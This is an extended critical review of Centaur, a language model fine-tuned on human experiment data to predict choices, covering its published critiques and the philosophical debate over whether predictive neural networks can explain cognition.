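Centaur also predicted how long people took to respond. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are more uncertain what to choose. Binz and colleagues used this as a linking hypothesis between the models' outputs and response times, measuring each model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the possible responses. Formulas based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. All three figures are inflated because they include variation explained by separate adjustments for groups within the data.

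Binz and colleagues used existing brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each brain region of each participant, they fitted a formula that predicted the region's activity from the numbers inside Centaur just before each choice and just after each result. They fitted each formula on two blocks of scans and tested it on a third. At every layer they compared, the numbers inside Centaur predicted brain activity better than those inside Llama.

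A second analysis used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences each. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the improvement was not statistically significant in any single layer.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that this evidence shows little about how the brain works. Both the brain and Centaur have to keep track of the task, so brain activity will correlate with the numbers inside Centaur even if the two do the task in completely different ways. Much of the match also comes from using a separate formula for each brain region. This seems right, so the scans show that Centaur contains information relevant to the task, but not that it processes this information as people do.

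### What Binz and colleagues claim about a unified theory

In 1990 Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called for "unified theories of cognition" that would explain memory, learning, decision-making and all other mental processes with a single set of mechanisms. A mechanism here means the parts and operations inside a system that together produce its behaviour.

In the 2024 preprint, Binz and colleagues called Centaur "the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition". They removed this phrase from the abstract and main argument of the 2025 paper, where they claim only that researchers can discover models that capture behaviour across a wide range of domains, and that such models could guide the development of theories. They end both versions by saying that the next step is to translate Centaur into a unified theory, so even in 2024 they did not claim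 that it already was one.

They also assessed Centaur against John Anderson and Christian Lebiere's version of Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind. Orr and colleagues, who include Lebiere, applied the same criteria and disagreed with the assessment.

| Criterion | Binz and colleagues | Orr and colleagues, on the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Behave as an almost arbitrary function of the environment | met | no |
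| Operate in real time | met | unspecified |
| Behave rationally, adapting effectively | met | unspecified |
| Use vast knowledge | met | yes |
| Cope with errors and the unexpected | met | yes, but hard to judge |
| Integrate diverse knowledge | met | maybe |
| Use language | met | yes |
| Have a sense of self | unclear | no |
| Learn from the environment | met | not in the usual sense |
| Acquire abilities through development | not met | unknown |
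| Arise through evolution | not met | unknown |
| Be realizable in the brain | met | no |

Many of the disagreements come from Orr and colleagues' distinction between the network's design, which can learn almost anything during training, and the finished model, whose weights no longer change. Binz and colleagues count Centaur's use of information in its prompt as learning, but Orr and colleagues do not, because the weights stay the same.

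To judge whether Centaur operates in real time, Binz and colleagues compare its speed with a person's. They say it takes about 30 minutes to simulate a session that takes a person 20 minutes. Orr and colleagues rightly object that Centaur's speed depends on the computer. A faster processor would close the gap without making Centaur any more like a person.

Newell considered the first criterion the most important. It requires a theory to allow for the flexibility of the mind, because people can follow almost any instruction. Critics object to flexibility in the theory itself, but a theory can meet Newell's criterion and still forbid a great deal, for example by limiting how many digits people can hold in memory while they follow an instruction.

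### Long lists and one-millisecond responses

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, praise Psych-101 but argue that Binz and colleagues never gave Centaur a severe test. A good average score over millions of choices does not show whether the model reproduces the specific effects psychologists use to decide between theories. Bowers and colleagues therefore changed some of the experiments in ways that should expose the limits of human abilities.

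One of these tests measured memory for digits. In the preprint, Centaur predicts people's responses in digit-span experiments much better than the specialised model does, scoring 0.56 against 0.94 (lower is better). But when Bowers and colleagues varied the length of the lists, they found no human-like limit on Centaur's recall. In posts summarising the results, Bowers (2025) reports that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly.

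The other test used a serial reaction task, in which people press keys as quickly as they can in response to a sequence of cues. Centaur had predicted accuracy well on this task. But Bowers reports that it predicted response times very badly, and that when asked to respond in one millisecond, it responded accurately in one millisecond. No person could do this, because nerve signals take far longer than that to get from the eye to the hand.

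The memory result is clearly a failed prediction. Repeating 256 digits is a task easily expressed in language, so it falls within the scope Binz and colleagues claimed for Centaur. Almost everyone would fail at it. Even a simple curve fitted to people's recall of short lists, falling to 50% at seven digits, would predict almost no chance of success at 256.

The likely cause is that the digits stay in the prompt, where a transformer can access any of them. Fine-tuning trained Centaur to match how people respond to lists like those in the training data, but nothing in its design makes it forget the digits in a much longer list. A theory that memory holds about seven items, or about two seconds of speech, applies to a list of 256 digits without further data.

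The result shows that Centaur does not simulate people in every experiment. It also counts against the claim that Centaur's design explains why people forget, because nothing in the design implies that they will.

The one-millisecond result is harder to interpret because it depends on how Centaur's output is linked to human response times. If the number Centaur generates is meant to be the time a person would take, the prediction is absurd. Binz and colleagues instead linked response times to Centaur's uncertainty, and the one-millisecond result doesn't contradict that link. But Psych-101 includes written response times for some tasks, such as "753.0ms", so it was reasonable for Bowers and colleagues to test the times Centaur generates.

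Orr and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that Centaur's task can differ from the one people did. In one experiment, people watched colours appear on a screen and had to press a key for one colour but not the other, while Centaur read sentences saying which colour had appeared. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given people the text version, and they doubt that people would use the same mental processes for both. This is a good reason not to treat success on the transcripts as evidence about vision or motor control, though it matters less for tasks that people also did by reading.

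### Predictions without instructions

Centaur may often predict well by exploiting habits that have little to do with the task. Imagine someone who presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A rule that always gives repetition a probability of 80% would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

on this person's choices, well ahead of guessing at 0.69. The rule needs no information about what the keys do. A specialised model such as prospect theory, which looks only at the amounts and odds on offer, can't use this habit at all.

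Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind. Centaur beat specialised models on some tasks even without the task description, but did worse than them on other tasks when it wasn't given the participant's earlier choices.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered Centaur's prompts on the four tasks where, by their account, it matches human behaviour best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial. In another, they deleted everything except the participant's choices. In the third, they kept the record but replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever came before or after. If Centaur had followed this order, it would have scored terribly, because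 it would have given every other response a very low probability.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also report that it did significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

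The condition with only choices is the strongest evidence for their conclusion, because a sequence such as J, J, I, J contains nothing about trees or gardens. The order to output J is a weaker test than it seems, because the record that follows it shows a participant who often pressed other keys. A sensible reader would soon conclude that this participant was ignoring the order. Centaur was meant to predict the participant, so it would have been wrong to keep predicting J. A fairer test would give Centaur the order with no record of earlier choices and have it generate a whole session. People given that order would press J nearly every time, and Centaur should too.

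These results make Centaur's lead over specialised models less impressive. Part of that lead comes from predicting that people will repeat what they just did, and a specialised model could gain from this too if it had a term for repetition. Repetition is a real part of human behaviour, though, so a complete theory should include it.

### Letting Centaur choose for itself

In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, the cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack praised Centaur as the first model to handle such a range of experiments "just like a human subject". Testing this claim requires Centaur to generate choices throughout an experiment, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's.

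Binz and colleagues ran such simulations on three tasks. One was the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and know in advance whether they will get one free choice or six. With six, it makes sense to use some to explore the less familiar machine. Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned 54.12 points on average, compared with their 52.78. On the two-step task, some simulated participants repeated choices that had been rewarded, some used the structure of the task, and some did both, the same mix found among real participants.

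In the third task, participants predicted other players' moves in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the players were people, but only 35% when they were artificial agents. Human participants had shown the same difference. Binz and colleagues say this verifies that Centaur "fails at predicting non-human behaviour". This overstates the result, because Centaur was simulating a human participant who finds artificial agents hard to predict. The task didn't test whether Centaur's probabilities could fit non-human data.

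Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this more directly. They simulated a simple learner that keeps an estimated value V for each of two slot machines, starting at 0.5. After choosing a machine and getting a reward r, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, it updates that machine's value by the rule

V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V).

A win on the first machine therefore raises its value to 0.75. The learner then chooses that machine again with a probability of

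e^(2.5 × 0.75) / (e^(2.5 × 0.75) + e^(2.5 × 0.5)) ≈ 65%.

For 50 trials the first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the two swapped. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did. Fine-tuning on people's choices had therefore improved predictions of a learner that was not a person, although the learner followed a rule that psychologists designed to resemble human learning.

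When Namazova and colleagues had the models make their own choices, Llama adapted to the swap more like the learner did, while Centaur adapted only weakly. In some runs Centaur kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random. Namazova and colleagues explain that a model can predict people well and still behave this way, because people mostly repeat their last choice. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right on most trials, but it may never switch when it makes its own choices.

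They also found that Centaur predicted people's choices on the horizon task about as well as a specialised model did. But Centaur's own choices were no different with six free choices than with one, whereas people's are. This conflicts with the simulations by Binz and colleagues, in which Centaur explored as people do. The two groups used different measures, and a model could earn a human-like total reward without exploring at the right times, but that doesn't fully explain the conflict.

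Finally, Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used for decades but which was not in the training data. People sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and must use feedback to notice when the rule changes. A specialised model beat Centaur at both predicting and generating behaviour. Centaur more often stuck with the old rule after a change, and more often abandoned a rule that was still working. Its earlier success on new tasks therefore does not extend to every new task.

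### Similar scores from other language models

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, dispute the inference that a model that behaves like people also works like them. They call this inference the ascription fallacy. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but a theory of how wings flap does not explain how an aeroplane flies. Similarly, a theory that explains people's choices need not explain why a model makes the same ones.

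LAPITHS, their framework for avoiding this mistake, rates an artificial system on how closely its performance matches people's, but also on how general it is and how far its internal structure resembles the mind's. They accept that no model can copy the mind in every respect, and quote an old joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same cat. Researchers therefore still have to decide which parts of the structure matter for a given question.

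New tests on the two-step task used other language models, which were given documents describing the task's structure instead of being fine-tuned on human choices. These models fit human behaviour almost as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Models with no fine-tuning on the task also matched brain scans about as well as Centaur did.

This weakens the case that training on ten million human choices gave Centaur something special, at least for this task. Binz and colleagues had found a clear gap between Centaur and plain Llama on it, but some of that gap may reflect how much information each model had about the task's structure. Centaur's scores on these tests can't show whether it works the way people do, because systems with different training reach similar scores.

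### What established theories exclude

Orr and colleagues contrast Centaur with two cognitive architectures, ACT-R and Soar. A cognitive architecture is a program that specifies the basic parts of the mind, such as a memory for facts and a set of if–then rules, and uses the same parts for every task. Anderson developed ACT-R, and Newell developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 models, but neither ACT-R nor Soar was among them.

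According to Orr and colleagues, a serious theory of the mind rules out some data. Their examples are memories that become more available over time, actions that grow stronger without reward, and better memory for longer lists of words. They say Centaur could reproduce all of these, along with almost any other data with a statistical pattern.

ACT-R shows how such a prohibition works. It gives each memory a strength of

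ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …),

where each t is the time since one of the occasions when the person used the memory, and d sets how quickly memories fade. Modellers usually set d to 0.5. If someone used a fact once, 100 seconds ago, its strength is about −2.3. After 10,000 seconds it is about −4.6, so the fact has become harder to recall.

ACT-R rules out memories that strengthen with time only because its users are committed to a positive d. If d were −0.5, the strength would rise from 2.3 to 4.6 under the same formula. ACT-R's users can also explain some exceptions. For example, people sometimes recall words on a second test that they missed on the first. An ACT-R modeller could say they silently rehearsed the words in between, which adds terms to the sum.

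The word-list example also needs a qualification. People generally recall more words in total from a long list than from a short one, but a smaller share of the list, so a theory that ruled out any improvement in recall with list length would be false.

Modellers using ACT-R or Soar also write new if–then rules for each task, which gives them much more freedom than setting a single number does. With suitable rules, an architecture can produce a wide range of behaviour, so Orr and colleagues overstate how much the architectures forbid. An architecture makes risky predictions only when its users set the numbers in advance and have an independent reason for the rules they write.

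ACT-R still has an advantage over Centaur. To make ACT-R allow memories that strengthen with time, researchers would have to change the sign of d or name some other process, and everyone could see which claim they had given up. They could retrain Centaur on data showing such memories, changing a hundred million numbers, without having to make any claim about how memory works.

### Whether predicting new people answers the charge of flexibility

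To show how flexible Centaur is, Orr and colleagues compare its size with the amount of data. They count 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and 10 million choices of at most 5 bits each, and conclude that there is 14 million times more model than data. But these figures give

(70 billion × 16) / (10 million × 5) = 22,400.

Binz and colleagues trained only the adapters, so the comparison should count only those weights. There are about 105 million of them at 16 bits each, which gives a ratio of roughly 34. The adapters could still, in principle, store every choice in the training data, and the overfitting that they saw with longer training suggests that the model had begun to do something like this.

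The scores on new participants are good evidence that the released version did not achieve its fit by memorising, but they do not resolve Orr and colleagues' deeper objection. Suppose that people on another planet remembered longer lists better, and that psychologists there trained a copy of Llama on 90% of their participants. It would probably predict the other 10% well too. Accurate predictions for held-out participants show that a model has learned the patterns in a population, but the same training method would have worked for many populations unlike ours. This flexibility belongs to the method, not to the finished Centaur model, whose weights are fixed.

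New tasks are better evidence because the patterns the model learned have to carry over to a situation outside its training. This is why Centaur's success with three slot machines was impressive and its failures at sorting cards and forgetting long lists were informative.

### What a failed prediction would falsify

Orr and colleagues ask what we should conclude if Centaur predicted no better than chance. The fault might lie in the training data, the fine-tuning, the transformer design or any of the 70 billion weights. They doubt that Centaur could make substantially wrong predictions, and conclude that "Centaur isn't even wrong!"

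The first part of this argument is the Duhem–Quine problem, which every theory faces. Researchers can narrow down the cause of a failed prediction by Centaur as they do with other theories. Binz and colleagues trained a smaller version, based on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, on the same data and found that it did less well on unfamiliar experiments. That points to the base model rather than the data.

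The second part is mistaken. Centaur has made substantially wrong predictions, including some found in tests by Bowers and colleagues that Orr and colleagues cite. Orr and colleagues seem to have dropped the distinction they used in discussing Newell's criteria. Centaur's design could be trained to match almost anything, but the trained model makes definite predictions that can be wrong about people.

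Their question still reveals a serious weakness. When people didn't show the limit that a theory of memory predicted, psychologists learned that the limit was not what they had thought. Centaur's ability to repeat 256 digits shows them only that Centaur is wrong about long lists. It doesn't refute any claim about human memory, because nobody had derived one from Centaur. Binz and colleagues suggest looking in its internal workings for hypotheses to test in experiments on people. They have also used its predictions to improve a simpler model of how people choose between products.

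The next version may make this weakness harder to notice. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* that the team plans to quadruple the training data and cover a broader range of people. Binz told Whalen that the current model is "probably the worst version of Centaur that we will ever have". The team has opened a repository for the new data, called Psych-201, and invited other researchers to contribute. If someone contributes experiments in which people fail to remember very long lists of digits, a model trained on them will probably fail too. It would then match people on the test that Centaur failed, but no one would have explained why people forget.

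## Whether prediction without understanding can explain

If a retrained Centaur correctly predicted forgetting, whether it also explained forgetting would depend on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

A common slip of the tongue shows how their accounts differ. People who mean to say "The key to the cabinets is on the table" sometimes say "are" instead of "is", a mistake known as agreement attraction. In 1991 the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller had people repeat openings like "The key to the cabinets" and finish the sentence. Participants sometimes matched the verb to the nearer noun, but mostly when that noun was plural. They rarely said "The keys to the cabinet is".

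Suppose that speakers wrongly say "are" in 10% of these completions, and that a language model predicts exactly that.

### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

Carl Hempel argued in the 1940s that we explain something by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For the slip, the deduction could run:

Speakers choose each verb in proportion to the network's probability for it. After "The key to the cabinets", the network assigns "is" nine times the probability of "are". So speakers say "are" in 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, of completions.

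Hempel thought that explanations and predictions have the same logical form, so a network that predicts well comes close to explaining by his standard. It would explain the rate of 10% better than it would explain any single slip, because he required a statistical explanation to make its outcome highly probable. The deduction may lack a law, because its first line is only a linking hypothesis about one network. But much of the science of the mind lacks laws too. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) points out that neuroscience has no fundamental theories like those of physics and relies on many different kinds of model.

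The usual objection to Hempel concerns a flagpole. When the Sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but only the first deduction explains anything. A language model may be like the shadow. It learned from text by people who make agreement errors, so its probability for "are" is partly an effect of those errors and can't also explain them.

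James Woodward (2003) handles the flagpole case by asking what would happen if someone intervened. Sawing the pole in half would shorten its shadow, but tampering with the shadow would not shorten the pole. On his view, to explain an outcome we have to find something that changes the outcome when we change it, and know how the outcome would change.

The network can answer some questions of this kind. If we replace "cabinets" with "cabinet", its probability for "are" should drop, just as speakers make fewer errors. A researcher could use this result to identify the grammatical number of the second noun as a cause of the error. But we might also want to know what happens if speakers have to hurry, or hold a list of words in memory as they talk. The network has no setting for either. Someone could add random noise to its internal numbers, but would need a reason to think that the noise corresponds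 to being in a hurry.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that a model explains only if at least some of its variables correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. The correspondence need not cover every detail. In subject-verb agreement, for example, some networks store whether the subject is singular or plural as a single value until they reach the verb. If speakers have a similar store, the match counts as part of an explanation. Even if the network predicts every agreement error, the rest of it explains nothing about speakers until someone proposes what it corresponds to.

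### The argument that networks only predict

Kodner and colleagues argue that networks are not scientific theories, because a theory has to provide an explanation that people can interpret and networks only predict. They add that companies keep the details of leading models secret. That is a good reason not to base research on those models, but it applies less to openly released ones.

They contrast this with how linguists explain agreement. In Minimalism, a later version of Chomsky's approach, the verb copies the subject's features, such as singular or plural, and sentence structure determines which noun it copies from. This explains why "she walks" is correct in most varieties of English and "she walk" is not. It also implies that no language makes verbs agree with whichever noun comes third.

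By Hempel's standard, that explains the grammar, but it doesn't explain the slip, because it implies only that "The key to the cabinets are" is ungrammatical. The table compares this explanation with the network and the proposed store.

| Account of the slip | Does the 10% rate follow? | Predicted effect of a singular second noun | Parts that speakers would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network with a linking hypothesis | Yes | Fewer errors | Unspecified |
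| Rule that the verb copies the subject's number | No | None | Unclear, unless the copying happens in speakers' heads |
| Store for one value, with a backup that favours the nearest noun | No, only the kind of error | Fewer errors | The store and the backup |

So the premise that theories must explain does not always favour grammars over networks. Whether it favours grammars depends on the account of explanation and on what we want explained.

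Kodner and colleagues also use the comparison with birds and aeroplanes to support the other premise, that networks only predict. They argue that a network may get agreement right without working as a speaker does, and they show how easily this can happen in BLiMP, a widely used set of grammar tests. In two thirds of its agreement sentences, the verb comes directly after the subject. In the others, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", a second noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun. A model that matched every verb to the first noun would therefore get full marks. This is a fault in the test, and researchers could fix it by adding sentences like "Behind the cabinets the key is rusting", where the first noun is not the subject.

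Kodner and colleagues' best evidence concerns the mistakes that children make. Children learning English treat irregular verbs as regular in 5% to 10% of cases, saying "feeled" for "felt", for example. They make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" for "winged", less than 0.2% of the time. Kodner and colleagues report that networks have repeatedly failed to show this difference, which is a good reason to think those networks learned verbs differently from children. But this is also a failed prediction, so predictions can tell us something about mechanisms when they concern the right behaviour.

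### Ptolemy's epicycles

Kodner and colleagues compare language models to the astronomy of Ptolemy, who in the second century put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In his system, each planet moves around a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle around the Earth. This accounts for why Mars sometimes seems to stop and travel backwards among the stars. At those times, the small circle carries it backwards faster than the large one carries it forwards. In fact, Mars seems to go backwards because the Earth is overtaking it.

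There is a good reason why Ptolemy's system predicted well. Seen from the Earth,

position of Mars = (Mars relative to the Sun) + (the Sun relative to the Earth).

If the orbits of the Earth and Mars were perfect circles, Mars's motion relative to the Earth would be the sum of a large circular motion and a smaller one, which is the core of Ptolemy's construction. His epicycle for Mars reproduces the effect of the Earth's own orbit. He had found a real relation between two motions but attributed both to Mars.

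Kodner and colleagues say that astronomers kept adding epicycles to epicycles until the Earth-centred system fitted observations better than that of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre. Historians have found little evidence of this. Owen Gingerich recalculated the standard planetary tables of the later Middle Ages and found that a single epicycle for each planet was enough to reproduce them. Copernicus also used small epicycles.

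Unlimited epicycles could match almost any path, but the Ptolemaic system that astronomers used had only a few, and it ruled out some observations. It kept Venus between the Earth and the Sun, so Venus could never look more than half lit. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that in Kepler's model these phases follow from Venus circling the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. They also follow from Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, so Galileo's observation refuted Ptolemy's system without showing that the Earth moves.

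So a theory can predict accurately for centuries, forbid observations that are later made, and still have the wrong mechanism. This supports Kodner and colleagues' warning about prediction, but not their conclusion that predictors aren't theories. Ptolemy's system was a false theory. It included definite claims about where the planets were, and Galileo's observations contradicted one of them. A trained language model includes no such claims about speakers until someone adds them.

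### Three replies to the demand for explanation

Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in 2017 that psychologists had concentrated so much on explaining behaviour that many of their elaborate theories had little or no known ability to predict it. They blamed the habit of reporting how well a model accounts for the same data it was fitted to, which rewards overfitting. They wanted psychologists to test models on new data, as machine learning researchers do. *Putting Psychology to the Test* makes the related complaint that bridges fall down when engineers get their calculations wrong, but a psychologist can misread the standard statistics for an entire career without a failure that exposes the mistake.

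This is a good reason not to trust an explanation merely because it makes sense to us. If an account of agreement errors can't predict which new sentences will cause them, we have little reason to believe it describes the right mechanism. But Kodner and colleagues could accept this and still deny that prediction is enough for a theory. Yarkoni and Westfall's evidence shows only that psychology needs more prediction.

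In 2022, the philosopher Emily Sullivan challenged a different part of the argument. According to Millière, she thinks we can learn about the world from a model without fully understanding how it works. The main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Doctors already know that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, which supports the link. She contrasts this with a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, where nobody has comparable evidence.

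Kodner and colleagues cite networks for detecting skin cancer as a warning. Some had learned to rely on rulers and surgeons' ink marks, which were more common in the photographs of cancers. The medical knowledge was sound, but these networks weren't using it, and researchers could tell only after finding out what the networks responded to. This favours Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart's stricter view, which Millière also describes, that we need some understanding of the model as well as evidence for the link. But Sullivan is right that understanding the model is not enough. Even if we knew every step by which a network arrives at "are", we wouldn't know whether speakers take the same steps.

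Ladyman and Nefdt avoid the demand for a mechanism by arguing that a scientific model can capture what is possible, probable or impossible in a system, which they call its modal structure, without capturing its causes. People had reliable thermometers long before they had a settled theory of what temperature is. On subject-verb agreement, they cite a network that Tal Linzen and colleagues trained in 2016 to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time overall, and 82% with as many as four distracting nouns between subject and verb. People also do worse as the number of distracting nouns grows.

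Ladyman and Nefdt conclude from results like these that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language, somewhere between Ptolemy's model of the solar system and Kepler's. This seems fair, but the standard is low, since they accept that even Earth-centred astronomy captured some modal structure. They also think that language models probably produce their outputs differently from people, so their defence is compatible with Kodner and colleagues' main worry. A network could be a good guide to which sentences English allows but not to how people produce them.

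### Whether hard tasks have few solutions

In a 2024 paper, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. They call this the contravariance principle. It gives a reason to expect networks and people to work alike, because two systems that both succeed at a very hard task are likely to have similar mechanisms.

In subject-verb agreement, for example, a system that must get "The keys to the cabinet are" right can't just match the verb to the nearest noun. If it must also get "Behind the cabinets the key is rusting" right, it can't just match the verb to the first noun either. But many procedures could still find the subject, and a large network can do much that the task doesn't require. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes its claim about minimal solutions to hard tasks, and networks with billions of weights may not be minimal.

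In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system, and both sides use them to say where they disagree. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. In subject-verb agreement, the problem is to give the verb the same number as its subject. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, such as storing "singular" until the verb arrives. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, which in people are neurons. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the last two levels are less distinct in neural networks.

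The convergence argument is about the algorithmic level. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) rely on it in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* when they propose language models as "model systems" for studying language. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, replies that there are plenty of exceptions in nature. Sharks and dolphins both have to find prey in the sea, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins listen for echoes. He also thinks the argument fits language poorly, because language is hard partly because it involves several different problems at once. He imagines aliens who become excellent conversationalists after reading nearly everything ever written, and sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours.

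Resnik's other counterexample comes from computing. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. One program starts at the beginning and adds until it reaches the number it needs. Another finds each number by first working out the two before it from scratch, and does the same for each of those. The two programs always give the same answers, but the first takes about twice as many steps to reach the 20th number as the 10th, while the second takes more than a hundred times as many.

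Here, timing shows a difference between the algorithms that can't be seen in the answers. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) want evidence of this kind about people. They accept that unlikely words are harder to process, and that language models measure this well. But a language model can produce the effect only through its probabilities, while other processes may contribute in people. They list cases where the probabilities don't fully account for the difficulty, including garden-path sentences and sentences that swap who did what to whom.

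Some researchers prefer models whose steps are meant to correspond to steps in the mind. One recent example is based on predictive coding, the idea that each stage of processing predicts the input from the stage below and passes on only its errors. Nair and Phillips report that this model predicts ordinary reading times about as well as language models of similar size. If so, researchers do not always have to give up accuracy to get a model they can interpret.

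In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process the sound, grammar and meaning of a sentence together, so language may be closer to a single hard problem than Resnik thinks. They also say that scientists who study dolphins would learn a lot if sharks with easily examined brains turned up. That is probably true, but it is a different defence. The scientists could learn from a shark because it hunts differently from a dolphin, but then the shark would not explain how dolphins hunt.

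The convergence argument also assumes that both systems face the same task. A language model has to predict enormous amounts of text, and can look back at the exact wording of thousands of words. A speaker has to say something useful before the listener loses interest, with a limited memory and far less experience of language. Some similarities are likely anyway, but we can't infer which ones from the fact that both tasks are hard, so researchers have to look for them one at a time.

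A defender could retreat to the computational level and claim only that people's difficulty follows from how improbable the words are. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) shows that this claim forbids nothing unless there is an independent reason to use particular probabilities. Suppose that three words could come next, and that they take 1, 2 and 3 units of time to read. We can give them probabilities in proportion to e^(−1), e^(−2) and e^(−3), or about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Their surprisals, calculated with natural logarithms, are then 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, and adding 0.59 to each gives the reading times exactly. The same method works for any other reading times, if the added constant can differ between contexts.

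### The same dispute about vision

Vision scientists have had a very similar argument. Networks trained to label photographs also predict activity in the visual areas of the brain, and many researchers consider them the best models of human vision. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object that the networks often rely on different features than people do.

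One experiment they discuss, by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, used altered pictures, such as the shape of a cat covered in elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so only about 22% of the time. In another experiment, Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues added a single pixel to each training picture that indicated what kind of object it showed. The network learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignored the object, so it did badly when the researchers removed the pixel.

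Comparisons with brain activity can miss such differences. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine network designs with brain scans of people looking at 62 pictures of objects. For each pair of pictures, they compared how differently a brain region responded to the two pictures with how differently the network did. Once trained and fitted to the scans, all nine designs matched the brain data well.

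We would expect this result if Cao and Yamins were right, because all nine networks had learned the same hard task, but we would also expect it if the comparison were too easy to pass. Marin Dujmović, Bowers and others have shown that two systems can score as very similar while using different features, as long as those features vary together in the test pictures. In ordinary photographs, for example, cats have both the shape and the fur of a cat. A test can separate the two explanations only if it includes pictures where the features conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin.

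*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) applies the same standard to rankings of networks. If one network predicts brain activity better than the others, that is weak evidence that it sees as people do, because the comparison was not designed to distinguish networks that see as people do from networks that don't.

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reject this criticism. They complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model, avoid public benchmarks, and want a separate model for each phenomenon. They also promise to add new comparisons with people to Brain-Score, their public platform that ranks networks by how well they match brains and behaviour. Wichmann (2023) adds that some newer networks rely on shape about as much as people do, and that current failures don't show what networks will never be able to do.

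The lack of a better model isn't evidence that the networks use the same features as people. Adding difficult experiments to a public benchmark is a more useful reply, because it tests every network on them. It helps less if the platform averages the results, since high scores on ordinary photographs can then offset low scores on the elephant-skinned cats. A newer network that was trained differently and relies on shape is a better candidate for a model of vision, but its success doesn't show that the earlier claims about ResNet-50 were right.

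### Evidence that a language model explains a decision

Unlike vision networks, chatbots can give reasons in words. Asked to predict whether someone will accept a bet, a language model may answer correctly and add that people hate losing money. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers too readily treat such answers as explanations. A model that predicts people's choices accurately has found patterns in them, but neither its accuracy nor the plausibility of its reasons shows that those reasons led people to choose as they did.

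Suppose we give people $200 and offer them a coin toss that would win them $110 or cost them $100. Most refuse. One possible reason is loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If losses count double, the bet is worth

0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45,

so refusing makes sense. Another possible reason is a general dislike of risk. A language model that has read psychology textbooks could offer either one, and its prediction would be right both times.

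Wang asks researchers to first say what the explanation is about, such as loss aversion, attention or a rule of thumb, and then find evidence that would come out differently if that explanation were wrong. For loss aversion, one test could change the point from which people measure losses. We could offer a second group a choice between $200 for certain and a coin toss for $310 or $100. The final amounts are the same as before, so people who care only about how much they end up with should choose as the first group did. But nobody now stands to lose money they already have, so someone who is averse only to losses would value the toss at 0.5 × $310 + 0.5 × $100 = $205 and take it.

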